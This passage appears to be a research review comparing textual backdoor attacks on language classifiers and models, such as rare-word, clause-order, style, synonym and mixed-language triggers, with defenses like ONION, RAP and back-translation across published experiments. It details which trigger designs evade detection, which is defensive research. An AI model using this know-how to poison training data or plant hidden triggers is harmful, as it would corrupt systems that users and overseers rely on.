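*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds one rare word to the input instead of deleting words. Before deployment, the defender adjusts that word's embedding until adding it to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected label by about 0.1 to 0.3. A trigger keeps that probability high, so RAP rejects an input if the probability falls too little. The defender needs the model's weights and has to guess which label the attacker is targeting.

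Yang and colleagues objected to ONION on two grounds, one of which was the number of model runs it needs. RAP runs the classifier twice per text and STRIP runs it 21 times with the usual twenty copies, while ONION needs over 200 runs of GPT-2 for an average IMDB review. This objection is fair about the amount of computation but less so about the delay.

Their other objection was that ONION can't remove long triggers. They tuned every defense to wrongly reject about 1% of clean texts with the protected label, then measured the share of triggered texts that got through, which for ONION means texts that still receive the attacker's label after deletion. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, 93.58% to 100% got through ONION on all five datasets, compared with at most 1.35% for RAP. When the trigger was a single rare word in reviews, only 3.46% to 7.72% got through ONION.

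RAP did much worse when other researchers tested it. These are the results Cui and colleagues obtained with their OpenBackdoor toolkit on SST-2:

| Defense | Accuracy, unattacked model | ASR, rare word | ASR, fixed sentence | ASR, syntax | ASR, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.10% | 100% | 100% | 86.08% | 77.30% |
| ONION | 86.77% | 20.50% | 95.50% | 92.65% | 82.55% |
| STRIP | 91.49% | 94.08% | 97.48% | 86.40% | 78.35% |
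| RAP | 45.74% | 91.01% | 45.94% | 31.58% | 52.12% |

Of the three defenses, only ONION worked against rare words, and it failed against every other trigger. It raised the ASR of the syntactic and style triggers, presumably because deleting words caused extra mistakes, some of which produced the attacker's label. STRIP had almost no effect, probably because its random replacements often remove the trigger word when a text contains only one, as Yang and colleagues had pointed out. The model's predictions then vary as much as they do for a clean text.

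RAP's results are hard to reconcile. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also tested it on BERT and SST-2 with a rare-word trigger, and only 0.61% of triggered texts got through. Cui and colleagues found an attack success rate of 91.01%. Papers therefore disagree about RAP as well as ONION, and a defense's results in its designers' tests may not carry over to tests by others.

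### Why ONION's results differ between papers

SST-2 with a BERT classifier is the best setting for comparing ONION's results, because four teams tested it there with the same kinds of trigger. The table shows the ASR after the defense. Chen and colleagues instead counted the triggered texts that got past it, which is nearly the same measure.

| Test | How the threshold was set | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Accuracy lost (rare-word model) |
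|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Tuned to protect accuracy | 40.30% | 75.60% | 0.94 |
| Qi and colleagues | 0 | 15.60% | 75.60% | 1.93 |
| Li and colleagues | At most 2 points lost in validation | 28.59% | 96.21% | 2.80 |
| Cui and colleagues | 0, the toolkit's default | 20.50% | 95.50% | 4.50 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5% of clean texts wrongly rejected | 17.43% | 100% | Not reported |

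For rare-word triggers, the threshold explains most of the spread in ASR. The most cautious threshold gives the highest ASR, and the other results lie between 16% and 29%. The threshold doesn't explain the spread for the fixed-sentence trigger, where the result from Qi and colleagues, who designed ONION, differs from the rest. They cut ASR by 24.40 points, while Li and colleagues cut it by only 3.79 points with the same trigger sentence. Perhaps Li and colleagues' classifier had learned to react to fragments of the sentence, so deleting a word or two made no difference.

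Deleting more words isn't always safer. On Yelp reviews, Yang and colleagues let ONION wrongly reject up to 0.5%, 1%, 3% or 5% of clean texts. The share of rare-word attacks that got through fell from 39.6% at the 0.5% limit to 3.5% at 1%, then rose to 7.0% at 3% and 11.6% at 5%. They suggested that ONION had begun to delete words that carried the reviewer's opinion. A negative review without its negative words can look positive, which was the label the attacker wanted.

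**Text length.** Results disagree most on IMDB, where reviews average about 230 words. Rare-word attacks succeeded against ONION 7.72% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test and 12.80% in Chen and colleagues', but Li and colleagues found that ONION cut the attack success rate by only 0.18 points. Li and colleagues inserted five triggers per review instead of one, so ONION was more likely to miss at least one, but this can't explain a reduction near zero unless ONION deleted hardly any words.

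The threshold is the more likely cause. Accuracy on IMDB fell by only 0.33 points, far less than the two points Li and colleagues allowed. In texts as long as IMDB reviews, suspicion scores are small fractions of a point. If their search tried only whole numbers, a threshold of 1 would miss almost every trigger, while 0 might delete so many ordinary words that accuracy would fall by more than the limit. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing thresholds from the range of score changes they observed, so the thresholds adjust to long texts.

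Chen and colleagues found that 41% to 46% of attacks on SST-2 got past ONION when the attacker inserted two rare words, compared with 17% for one word. They argued that deleting one trigger hardly changes perplexity while the other remains. But ONION's score for a word depends mainly on that word, and a second outlier only slightly raises the average the score has to exceed. A simpler explanation is that ONION now has to catch both words. If it catches each one 83% of the time, it misses at least one in 32% of texts, which accounts for roughly half of the rise. On IMDB, one of the two-word attacks got through less often than the one-word attack, 6.80% against 12.80%.

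ONION often deletes insults because they are rare words. Yang and colleagues noted that this can lead the classifier to label an offensive message inoffensive, as the attacker wants. In their tests, 52.20% of rare-word attacks on Twitter messages got past ONION, and in some of these it may have deleted the insult along with the trigger. Their tuning wouldn't have revealed this because it counted mistakes only on clean texts that the classifier had labeled inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive message usually leaves it inoffensive.

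This also helps to explain why ONION lost 13.5 points of clean accuracy in the test by Sagar and colleagues. They gave another reason: some Jigsaw comments weren't in English, and GPT-2 couldn't produce a perplexity for them. The measure may also matter. Yang and colleagues reported macro F1 on Jigsaw, which weights each class equally, and their clean model scored 80.79%, close to Sagar and colleagues' starting 82.44%. If Sagar and colleagues used macro F1 too, mistakes on the much smaller toxic class would have counted heavily. Offensive language can't be the whole explanation, because ONION with a tuned threshold lost less than a point on average on Li and colleagues' tweets. Its remaining ASR of 67.76% is easier to understand, since the trigger consisted of common words.

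**Cleaning the training data.** Cui and colleagues also used ONION to delete outlier words from the training examples. The fixed sentence then had an ASR of 49.78%, compared with 95.50% when ONION cleaned the incoming text. BKI did better than ONION in this test, although Qi and colleagues had found it much weaker. It left an ASR of 15.79% for the rare word, against ONION's 29.93%, and 33.55% for the sentence. Which defense works better therefore depends partly on the experiment.

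### Source code and recent tests

ONION can check source code if the defender changes the language model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on source code. The change makes sense because a model trained mostly on prose would assign low probability to much ordinary code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) also describes ONION's score for code.

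ONION's formula suggests that a strange name that appears once in a program should stand out, much as "mn" does in a film review. An inserted line of conventional code should be harder to remove, because its parts predict one another like the words of a fixed sentence. Deletion is also riskier in code than in prose, because a program that loses a bracket or a variable name may no longer run, while a review can usually lose a word and keep its meaning.

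Newer work on ordinary text hasn't changed the overall conclusion. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) still called ONION "one of the few effective algorithms" for checking incoming text, but only against inserted triggers. In the 2026 TrapVLA tests on robot instructions, fluent inserted triggers also defeated ONION.

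## Does back-translation remove triggers, and why does sentence structure survive it?

Deleting words can't help when no single word is out of place. Back-translation rewords the whole text, whether or not anything in it looks suspicious.

A translation system turns an input x into a foreign sentence z that is probable given x. A second system, without access to x, turns z into an English sentence x′ that is probable given z. x′ can therefore keep only what z carries, which is the meaning of x but not its English wording. A meaningless string such as "bb" adds nothing to the meaning, so a system trained on ordinary translations may well leave it out. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) justifies back-translation this way, on the condition that the trigger is an unnatural, rare phrase.

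Back-translation may fail to remove a trigger word for two reasons. Translation systems copy names, codes and abbreviations that they can't translate, and they could copy a trigger like "bb" in the same way. An ordinary word usually has an ordinary equivalent in the other language, which often translates back into the same word. When Sagar and colleagues translated an eighteen-word sentence into German and back, only one word changed: "to get yourself" became "to find yourself". *Kallima* (2022) reports that back-translation through Chinese tends to turn other tenses into the present and to correct prepositions. These changes don't alter the order of the clauses.

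### A trigger made of clause order

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues introduced back-translation as a defense against textual backdoors and tested whether their own syntactic trigger could withstand it. They used the same datasets as the ONION tests (SST-2, the OLID tweets and AG's News) and the same three models (a BiLSTM, BERT, and BERT further trained on clean data).

They compared three kinds of trigger. The rare-word attack inserted as many words per text as in the ONION tests. The fixed-sentence attack inserted "I watched this movie" for SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" for the other two datasets. For the syntactic trigger, a paraphrasing network called SCPN rewrote each sentence as a subordinate clause, a comma and a main clause. For example, it changed "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

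Only 0.01% of the SST-2 training sentences originally had this structure, so almost no ordinary example contradicted the link between the structure and the attacker's label. Without a defense, the syntactic trigger had an attack success rate above 91% in all nine combinations of dataset and model.

A syntactic trigger works only if the classifier registers clause order as well as words. To test this, Qi and colleagues paraphrased half of SST-2 with SCPN, froze each backdoored model and trained a small classifier on top of it to identify the paraphrased sentences. Its accuracy was 96.58% on BERT, 93.23% on BERT after further training on clean data, and 78.4% on the BiLSTM. The models' attack success rates (ASR) on SST-2 only partly followed this order. BERT had the highest ASR, but the BiLSTM's was slightly higher than that of BERT after further clean training (93.08% against 91.53%). The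 small classifier may also have detected other traces of SCPN, such as awkward wording, and the backdoor may have relied on them too.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the triggers. They mixed 40 triggered SST-2 sentences with 160 ordinary ones, and three annotators voted on whether a person had written each sentence or a machine had altered it. Their performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of altered sentences they found with the share of flagged sentences that were in fact altered. The score was 86.77 for the fixed-sentence trigger, 72.50 for the rare-word trigger and 9.90 for the syntactic trigger.

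A second team, in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), found the syntactic trigger easier to spot than *Hidden Killer* did, using the same numbers of sentences and annotators. On SST-2, the average of the F1 scores for altered and ordinary sentences was 65.3 for the syntactic trigger, compared with 49.45 in *Hidden Killer*. The rare-word scores were close, at 81.2 and 82.81. The difference in the syntactic scores may come from sentences that SCPN handles badly. For example, it turned "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" into "when you were an hour, it was a success".

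Such failures also make the ASR harder to interpret, because any classifier may mislabel a paraphrase that loses the reviewer's opinion. Shen and colleagues found that, when trained only on clean data, a BERT gave the attacker's label to 25.46% of the syntactic SST-2 sentences and an LSTM to 47.59%. On OLID and AG's News the figures were about 4 to 6%.

### Why ONION has nothing to delete

The syntactic trigger is hard for ONION to detect because it lowers a sentence's average perplexity (186.72, against 224.36 for ordinary SST-2 sentences). *Hidden Killer* also reports that an automatic checker found an average of 3.94 grammatical errors in the triggered sentences, 3.51 in ordinary sentences and 5.26 in sentences with rare words.

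Low perplexity can't be the whole explanation, though. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* reports that the syntactic trigger raised the average perplexity of AG's News texts from 187.6 to 216.8. Yet in *Hidden Killer*, ONION lowered the trigger's ASR on that dataset only from 99.92% to 97.66% with a BERT classifier.

ONION fails because no single word accounts for the trigger. Removing "When" from the sentence about the child would leave "you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the part after the comma would be harder to predict. ONION would therefore probably give "When" a low or negative score. Even if ONION deleted the word, the sentence would still have two clauses separated by a comma, which might be enough to activate the backdoor.

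Across the nine combinations, ONION lowered the syntactic trigger's ASR by an average of 1.2 points, and never below 91%. It lowered the rare-word trigger's ASR to between 31% and 63%.

### Through Chinese and back

Qi and colleagues therefore tried two defenses that rewrite the whole sentence. The first, back-translation, used Google's translation service to translate each SST-2 test sentence into Chinese and back. The second, structure alteration, forced every sentence into one common structure. The table shows the results for BERT without further clean training.

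| SST-2, BERT | No defense | ONION | Back-translation | Structure alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, rare word | 100% | 40.30% | 49.94% | 58.27% |
| ASR, fixed sentence | 100% | 81.31% | 53.79% | 66.37% |
| ASR, syntax | 98.18% | 98.02% | 91.64% | 61.97% |
| Accuracy of a model without a backdoor | 92.20% | 91.32% | 85.11% | 82.02% |

Back-translation worked clearly better than ONION against the fixed-sentence trigger. ONION fails there because the words of the sentence predict one another, but translation can still change them. "I watched this movie" can easily come back as "I saw this film", which means the same thing but may no longer activate the backdoor. Against the rare-word trigger, ONION did better and reduced accuracy much less.

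Much of the attack still works at an ASR of 50%. The BERT without a backdoor misclassified 14.89% of back-translated reviews. If a trigger always works when it survives translation, and the classifier otherwise makes mistakes at that rate, then the rare word survived in about 41% of the reviews and the fixed sentence in about 46%. The true figures would be lower if translation did more damage to negative reviews than to positive ones, because only negative reviews count toward the ASR here.

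The syntactic trigger survived back-translation in almost every case. Its ASR fell by 6.54 points on BERT, 7.82 points on BERT after further clean training and 5.83 points on the BiLSTM. Subtracting the 25.46% ASR that Shen and colleagues measured on a clean BERT leaves a backdoor effect on BERT of about 73 points before back-translation and about 66 after.

### Why clause order comes back intact

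A translator has to replace every English word, but it doesn't have to rearrange the sentence. If the other language can put a clause like "when you see a child suffer" at the front of a sentence, the simplest faithful translation keeps it there, and the same is true when translating back into English.

Research on paraphrasing suggests that back-translation usually preserves sentence structure. In *ParaAMR*, Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2023) compared large collections of paraphrases, including one made by translating English sentences into Czech and back, and noticed that back-translation mostly replaced words with synonyms. For example, a question beginning "If I wanted to paddle down the river" became "If I wanted to row down a river".

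They also counted the edits needed to turn the top three layers of a sentence's grammatical tree, which describe the broad arrangement of clauses, into those of its paraphrase. The average was 3.28 for the Czech back-translations and 5.86 for their own method, which converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, picks a new starting point in the graph and generates a sentence from there.

Huang and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 paraphrases from each collection for differences in structure. The instructions illustrated the highest rating with a pair of sentences in which "if tomorrow is sunny" moves from the end to the front. Moving such a clause from the front to the end would break the syntactic trigger. Only 16.7% of the ratings for Czech back-translations were the highest, while 38.3% were the lowest, meaning the sentences were almost the same. Even for the meaning-graph method,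 only 18.2% of ratings were the highest.

Translating through Chinese may also have helped the trigger survive. Wang (2006), in *The Information Structure of Adverbial Clauses in Chinese Discourse*, counted the positions of subordinate clauses in Chinese magazine articles and fiction. Time clauses came before the main clause in 217 of 218 cases, and conditional clauses in 105 of 109. Diessel (2005), in *Competing motivations for the ordering of main and adverbial clauses*, reports that conditional clauses also tend to come first in English, but that time clauses are common in both positions and causal clauses usually come last.

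Written Chinese puts a "when" clause at the front of the sentence, so a clause already at the front in English can stay there. If the clause is at the end of the English sentence, translation into Chinese would probably move it to the front, and translation back into English might leave it there. Back-translation through Chinese could then add the trigger structure to harmless text. *Hidden Killer* doesn't discuss this possibility.

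One of its results fits the idea. Back-translation lowered the clean accuracy of the BERT model with the syntactic backdoor by 10.29 points, compared with 7.09 for the BERT model without a backdoor. Back-translation may have put a clause at the front of some negative reviews and so set off the backdoor. But the gap didn't appear in the BiLSTM or in the BERT model trained further on clean data, so the evidence is weak.

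Sending the same triggered sentences through several languages would show how much the choice of language matters. The defense table in *Triggerless* describes back-translation through German, but its figures for the rare-word and syntactic triggers are identical to those in *Hidden Killer*, which used Chinese, so they don't appear to be new measurements. The German figure for a BERT without a backdoor is new. Back-translation through German lowered that model's accuracy by about 2.5 points, to 89.79%, whereas Chinese lowered it by 7.09 points.

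### Forcing every sentence into a common structure

Structure alteration targets the syntactic trigger directly. Qi and colleagues ran every test sentence through SCPN, the same network that had created the triggered sentences, but set the output structure to a plain subject followed by a verb phrase. This is the most common structure in SST-2, found in 32.16% of the training sentences. If SCPN produces that structure, "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" loses its opening clause and therefore the trigger.

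The ASR of the syntactic trigger fell to 61.97% on BERT, the best result of the three defenses. It fell to 56.59% on BERT with further clean training and to 69.12% on the BiLSTM. Part of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary classification error. SCPN had rewritten each triggered sentence twice before it reached the classifier, and one rewriting made a clean LSTM give the attacker's label to nearly half of the sentences. Subtracting the error rates from Shen and colleagues leaves a backdoor effect of about 37 points on BERT and 22 on the BiLSTM, roughly half of what it was before the defense. The true effect may be smaller, because the second rewriting probably caused more errors.

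*Hidden Killer* can't settle this because it tested the sentence-level defenses only on SST-2, where a clean classifier makes the most mistakes on paraphrased text. The remaining ASR would have been much easier to interpret on OLID or AG's News, where a clean BERT gave the attacker's label to only about 4% and 6% of syntactic sentences, respectively.

The defense also depends on knowing what kind of trigger to expect. It did worse than back-translation against the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers, since a paraphraser that rearranges clauses can still copy the words. It also assumes that the trigger is an unusual structure. When Qi and colleagues used the most common structure as the trigger in a separate experiment, the attack still succeeded 88.90% of the time on validation data. Forcing every sentence into that structure would then add the trigger to every input.

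In a footnote, Qi and colleagues wrote that both sentence-level defenses damage clean accuracy so much that they are "not practical". A rough calculation supports them. On the BERT with the rare-word backdoor, back-translation prevented about 50 attacks per 100 triggered inputs and caused about 6 extra mistakes per 100 clean ones. It reduced the total number of wrong answers only if more than about 11% of all inputs carried the trigger. For the syntactic backdoor, the share would have to exceed 61%. Few defenders would expect even a tenth of their inputs to be attacks, though some would accept more extra mistakes per attack prevented, because a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

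### What better translators changed

The accuracy figures in *Hidden Killer* reflect the translators and classifiers of 2021, and later tests found much smaller accuracy losses. Trigger removal improved less, and in a different pattern.

Sagar and colleagues also tried back-translation through German on their toxic comments, where the backdoor trigger is a combination of several ordinary words. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.56 points and left an ASR of 43.43%, higher than any of their other random or rewriting methods. They suggested that translation had changed the sentence structure slightly but left the trigger words in place. If the trigger had three words, an ASR of 43% would mean that each one survived about three times in four. Back-translation was also their slowest defense, taking 142 minutes for 5,000 comments, which they blamed on a slow component of the translation software.

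*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) repeated the *Hidden Killer* defenses on larger models, again using SST-2 and translation through Chinese. The table shows the ASR after back-translation, next to the earlier result for BERT.

| Trigger | BERT | Qwen2-72B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 49.94% | 56.67% | 54.42% | 56.56% |
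| Fixed sentence | 53.79% | 79.08% | 75.67% | 74.96% |
| Syntax | 91.64% | 64.25% | 49.56% | 49.56% |

The rare word survived about as often as before, but the order of the other two triggers reversed, with the fixed sentence now surviving more often. That sentence was "I watched this movie" in the BERT test and "no cross, no crown" in the test by Hou and colleagues. A proverb with a repeated pattern is more likely to come back word for word than a plain statement with many equivalents. That would explain much of the rise, and it makes results for one trigger sentence a poor guide to results for another.

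The syntactic attack's larger drop is harder to explain. The undefended attack was already weaker on the two Llama models, at 83.55% and 82.13%, but back-translation removed 33 or 34 points instead of 6.54. Perhaps a newer translator smoothed out SCPN's clumsier sentences, such as "when you get back, it's over", which SCPN produced for "over and over again". If the backdoor had partly learned this awkwardness instead of clause order, a fluent translator would remove part of the trigger, and a better-written syntactic trigger should survive more often.

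Structure alteration did worse than back-translation against the syntactic trigger on all three models, leaving ASRs of 77.41%, 58.33% and 64.80%, although it had done far better in *Hidden Killer*. Both defenses reduced accuracy less than before, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points on the models without a backdoor.

GPT-5 was the strongest translator in these tests. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it to translate requests for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, into Chinese and back. The backdoors made three code-writing models add a hidden component to the design. The three triggers were the string "cf" inserted three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security" in the task description. The table averages the ASRs of the three models on two sets of design problems.

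| Trigger | VerilogEval, no defense | VerilogEval, back-translation | ResBench, no defense | ResBench, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" three times | 90.2% | 51.5% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 89.1% | 68.2% | 89.9% | 73.2% |
| "security" | 88.2% | 86.1% | 93.5% | 37.5% |

Back-translation did not reduce the quality of the designs. On VerilogEval, the share that passed their tests on the first attempt was at least as high as for models without a backdoor, and about five percentage points higher for one model. The defense no longer had the drawback that made it impractical in 2021, but on VerilogEval the rare string survived it about as well as it had survived Google's system.

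Yang and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 may preserve "cf" and the fixed sentence when it translates, and may turn "security" into a synonym such as "secure" or "safe". Whether a synonym still activates the backdoor depends on the model. With "security" as the trigger, the ASR on ResBench after back-translation was 5.36% for CodeLlama and 66.07% for Qwen2.5-Coder. An instruction like "Make sure the code is correct" is part of the user's request, so a good translator should keep it. On ResBench, that sentence had an ASR of 91.07% on CodeLlama both before and after back-translation.

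## Why do style, synonym and mixed-language triggers get through?

ONION removes words that are improbable in context, so it misses triggers that don't depend on any single word. Back-translation removes features that aren't needed to restate the text, so a trigger survives if the translator keeps the feature it depends on. The clause order that Qi and colleagues used as a trigger in *Hidden Killer* usually got past both defenses. Triggers based on writing style, synonym choice, grammatical mood or mixed languages also get past ONION, but some should survive rewriting better than others.

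### What deletion and paraphrase can remove

ONION compares how improbable each word is with the average for its text, so a trigger word only has to look ordinary beside the words around it. Biblical diction makes many words less probable at once, which raises that average. "Thereof" may stand out less beside "behold" and "unto" than in a plain film review.

ONION may delete part of a spread-out trigger and still leave enough to activate the backdoor. Suppose it deletes each trigger word independently with a probability of 30%. A one-word trigger survives 70% of the time. If a backdoor needs six words together, they all survive only 12% of the time, but if it needs any three of the six, at least three survive 93% of the time. So spreading a trigger over a text helps the attacker only if the model responds to part of it. The toxic-comment backdoor of Sagar and colleagues did not, because it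 needed all its words. A model that learns a style from thousands of different sentences sees different cues in each, so it has to respond to only some of them at a time.

Paraphrasing tends to preserve the meaning and the order of clauses, but not an odd choice of word unless that word affects the meaning.

### Style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues used STRAP, a style-transfer model, to rewrite part of the training data in biblical English. They tested BERT and the smaller ALBERT and DistilBERT on SST-2, AG News and a hate-speech dataset. Averaged over the nine model-dataset combinations, ONION cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 66.92 points for rare-word triggers, 45.49 for a fixed-sentence trigger and 0.83 for the style trigger. ONION still lowered the clean accuracy of the style-backdoored classifiers by about two points on SST-2.

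Researchers disagree about whether biblical style raises perplexity. Qi and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 161.8 for SST-2 sentences in biblical style, below the 171.9 they measured for sentences with a fixed sentence inserted. Cui and colleagues found a large increase. ONION failed in both tests. In Cui and colleagues' test, each sentence had become less probable as a whole, and deleting any one word presumably reversed little of the increase.

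An attacker can't make the style too subtle, because the model has to learn it. When Qi and colleagues trained BERT to tell restyled SST-2 sentences from the originals, it was right 94.69% of the time for biblical style and 78.43% for the style of tweets. Used as triggers, the two styles had attack success rates of 94.70% and 72.30%. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that distinct styles such as the Bible's are also easier to spot as outliers, but that an attacker can choose a style between the two extremes.

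You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, later used a subtler trigger, a single attribute of a style, such as internet slang without the hashtags of a typical tweet. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the slang trigger had an attack success rate of 97.3% on SST-2. Human inspectors overlooked 64.3% of the slang examples, compared with 54.3% of examples written in a full tweet style. ONION didn't reduce the success of the attacks.

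Stronger language models don't make ONION work against style triggers. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-2 with Mistral and Llama 3.1 and counted the general instructions and support tickets in which at least one word scored above a threshold set on clean text.

| Trigger | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 1.5–3% |
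| Rare word | 78.5–83% |
| Fixed sentence | 8–10% |
| Six styles | 0–11% |

The biblical style was never flagged. Some styles had lower perplexity than ordinary text. Instructions in a step-by-step style, for example, averaged 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the original instructions. A filter that flags only high perplexity can't catch these styles.

Some styles had a drawback for the attacker, though. With a legal style as the trigger, the backdoored Llama 3.1 model also produced the attacker's text on 73.5% of the ordinary support tickets, so the backdoor would soon be noticed.

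None of these studies reports how well paraphrasing removes a style trigger, but there is reason to expect it to work better than it does on clause-order triggers. STRAP itself relies on a paraphraser that removes style. It learns biblical English by turning biblical sentences into plain paraphrases and training a model to reverse the process. Qi and colleagues suggested restyling incoming text before classifying it, but warned of side effects on normal inputs. ParaFuzz, a detector that compares a model's answers before and after a paraphrase, also depends on the paraphrase removing the style. A translator who aims to preserve tone might keep the style.

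### Synonyms

A synonym trigger replaces words instead of adding them. In *Turn the Combination Lock*, Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained a small network together with the classifier to choose substitutes that set off the backdoor. The substitutes came from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. In one example, "Almost gags on its own gore" became "Practically gags around its own gore". The network chooses different substitutes for the same word in different sentences, so no fixed word is the trigger.

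When ONION deletes a substituted synonym such as "practically", it doesn't restore the original word, "almost". On SST-2 with BERT, ONION cut the attack success rate of inserted rare words from 100% to 17.8%, but it cut the rate of learned synonyms only from 97.2% to 92.9%. Across three datasets and two sizes of BERT, it never lowered the synonym attack's success rate by more than 4.5 points.

Two of their comparisons support the idea that ONION needs an outlier. The first used a simpler attack that always chose the rarest available synonym. Its attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 was only 55.2%, and ONION cut that by 14.1 points, probably because rare synonyms are more surprising. The second used the learned attack with synonyms from WordNet, which offers fewer of them. ONION cut its ASR on SST-2 from 92.1% to 76.6%. When fewer words can be replaced, each one matters more to the backdoor,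 so deleting one does more damage. On the two datasets with longer texts, using WordNet made little difference.

*Turn the Combination Lock* doesn't test a paraphrase defense, but synonym triggers should be more vulnerable to rewording than to deletion. In news texts, the attack often replaced "says" with "speaks" or "utters", and translation would probably turn "study utters" back into "study says". A faithful translation would keep substitutions that changed the meaning, such as "weeks" of legal wrangling for Microsoft instead of "years". How much of the attack would survive depends on how many substituted words the model needs to recognize the trigger.

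### Two grammatical triggers at once

Hou and colleagues combined the opening subordinate clause used in *Hidden Killer* with the subjunctive mood, so that a review stating something as fact becomes one presenting it as hypothetical. Averaged across three models and three datasets, ONION lowered ASR by just over 47 points for the two insertion attacks, 6.43 points for the syntactic trigger and 2.17 points for the combined trigger.

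The combination also held up better against rewriting, which Hou and colleagues tested only on SST-2:

| Combined trigger, ASR on SST-2 | Qwen2-72B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.67% | 99.18% | 99.78% |
| ONION | 98.24% | 98.79% | 99.29% |
| Back-translation through Chinese | 91.65% | 72.98% | 79.02% |
| Forcing a common structure | 86.55% | 77.10% | 82.76% |
| Subjunctive alone, no defense | 86.71% | 86.55% | 89.07% |

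The last row explains much of this. The subjunctive set off the backdoor in most cases even without the special clause order, so a rewrite has to remove both. Forcing every sentence into a plain structure removes the opening clause at best, and the remaining ASR was close to what the subjunctive achieved alone, especially on Qwen2. The subjunctive is hard to remove because it is part of the meaning, so translating "if the plot were better" as "the plot is better" would be a mistake.

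Back-translation may even have added the trigger to harmless reviews. As with the syntactic trigger, translation through Chinese may have moved clauses to the front of sentences. All three models lost more accuracy with the combined backdoor (4.51 to 8.51 points) than without a backdoor (at most 3.30 points). Hou and colleagues don't examine the cause of this difference.

### Mixed languages

*CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a sequence of languages as the trigger. A text that begins in Chinese, continues in English and ends in German activates the backdoor, whatever its content. The experiments covered SST-2, multilingual Amazon reviews and a question-answering dataset.

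Zheng and colleagues adapted ONION for this test. It deleted the most suspicious word when the trigger was a rare word, and the most suspicious sentence for the other triggers. It left texts of fewer than two sentences unchanged. They applied it to both the training data and the incoming text. The table shows the ASR on Llama 3 8B before and after each defense.

| Trigger and defense | SST-2 | Amazon reviews | Question answering |
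|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, ONION | 100% → 10.0% | 75.0% → 62.5% | 67.0% → 34.5% |
| Fixed sentence, ONION | 100% → 4.5% | 100% → 38.5% | 99.0% → 45.5% |
| Biblical style, ONION | 84.5% → 93.5% | 78.5% → 97.5% | 56.0% → 25.0% |
| Mixed languages, ONION | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97.5% |
| Mixed languages, translation | 100% → 35.5% | 100% → 34.5% | 100% → 33.0% |

The fixed sentence did unusually badly because this version of ONION could delete all of it. ONION probably didn't cause the rise in the style attack on SST-2. Many SST-2 texts are a single sentence, which this version leaves unchanged, so the rise may be ordinary variation between training runs.

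The mixed-language result is puzzling. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that the ASR fell to zero whenever they removed one of the three languages, swapped two of them or replaced one with another. Deleting a sentence should sometimes remove a language too, yet it hardly weakened the attack. The deleted sentence may rarely have been the only one in its language, or the model, which trained on texts that ONION had already trimmed, may have learned whatever sequence was left as the trigger.

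TranslateDefense, the defense that worked, translates any text in several languages into one of them, chosen at random. This fits the general argument, since translation keeps the meaning and removes the mixture of languages. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining ASR of about a third to the translations themselves, whose wording differs from that of ordinary text and can serve as a trigger. That explanation makes sense because they also translated the poisoned training examples, which kept the attacker's label. The random choice among three languages may matter too, since a backdoor that survived fully in one language and failed in the others would also give an ASR of about a third, but they don't report results by language.

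Someone who receives a finished model and translates only the incoming text might therefore do better than the table suggests, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. The model would have learned the original sequence of three languages, and altering that sequence brought the ASR to zero. It wouldn't have been trained on translated data, so it couldn't have learned the translator's habits as a new trigger.

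TranslateDefense barely changed clean performance, but each clean test text was in a single language, so there was nothing to translate. The defense would affect honest users who mix languages. If someone asks in English for help with the wording of a German letter, translating the letter removes the wording they asked about.

### How much of a style attack is the trigger?

Style transfer can change what a text means. If it turns a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that labels the result "positive" is correct. Shen and colleagues argue that such changes in meaning, along with other ordinary errors, account for most of the measured success of style attacks. They again isolate the trigger's effect by subtracting the clean model's ASR from the poisoned model's. The results for BERT and the biblical style were as follows.

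| Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Hate speech | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |
| AG News | 83.27% | 97.64% | 14.37 |

Across four styles, three classifiers trained only on clean data gave the attacker's label to between 79% and 85% of the restyled SST-2 sentences. The gap between poisoned and clean models was far larger for the syntactic trigger, at about 73 points with BERT on SST-2.

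Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high rates on clean models. Some restyled sentences are so unlike the classifier's training data that its predictions are guesses, and a perplexity test put 21.1% of the poetry-style SST-2 sentences in this group. Others no longer match their original label, such as "this is the great work of polanski", which is labeled negative in the test set. The *CL-Attack* paper has a similar example, in which the biblical version of "Love it. Going to order another one" leaves out the second order and mentions the writer's soul.

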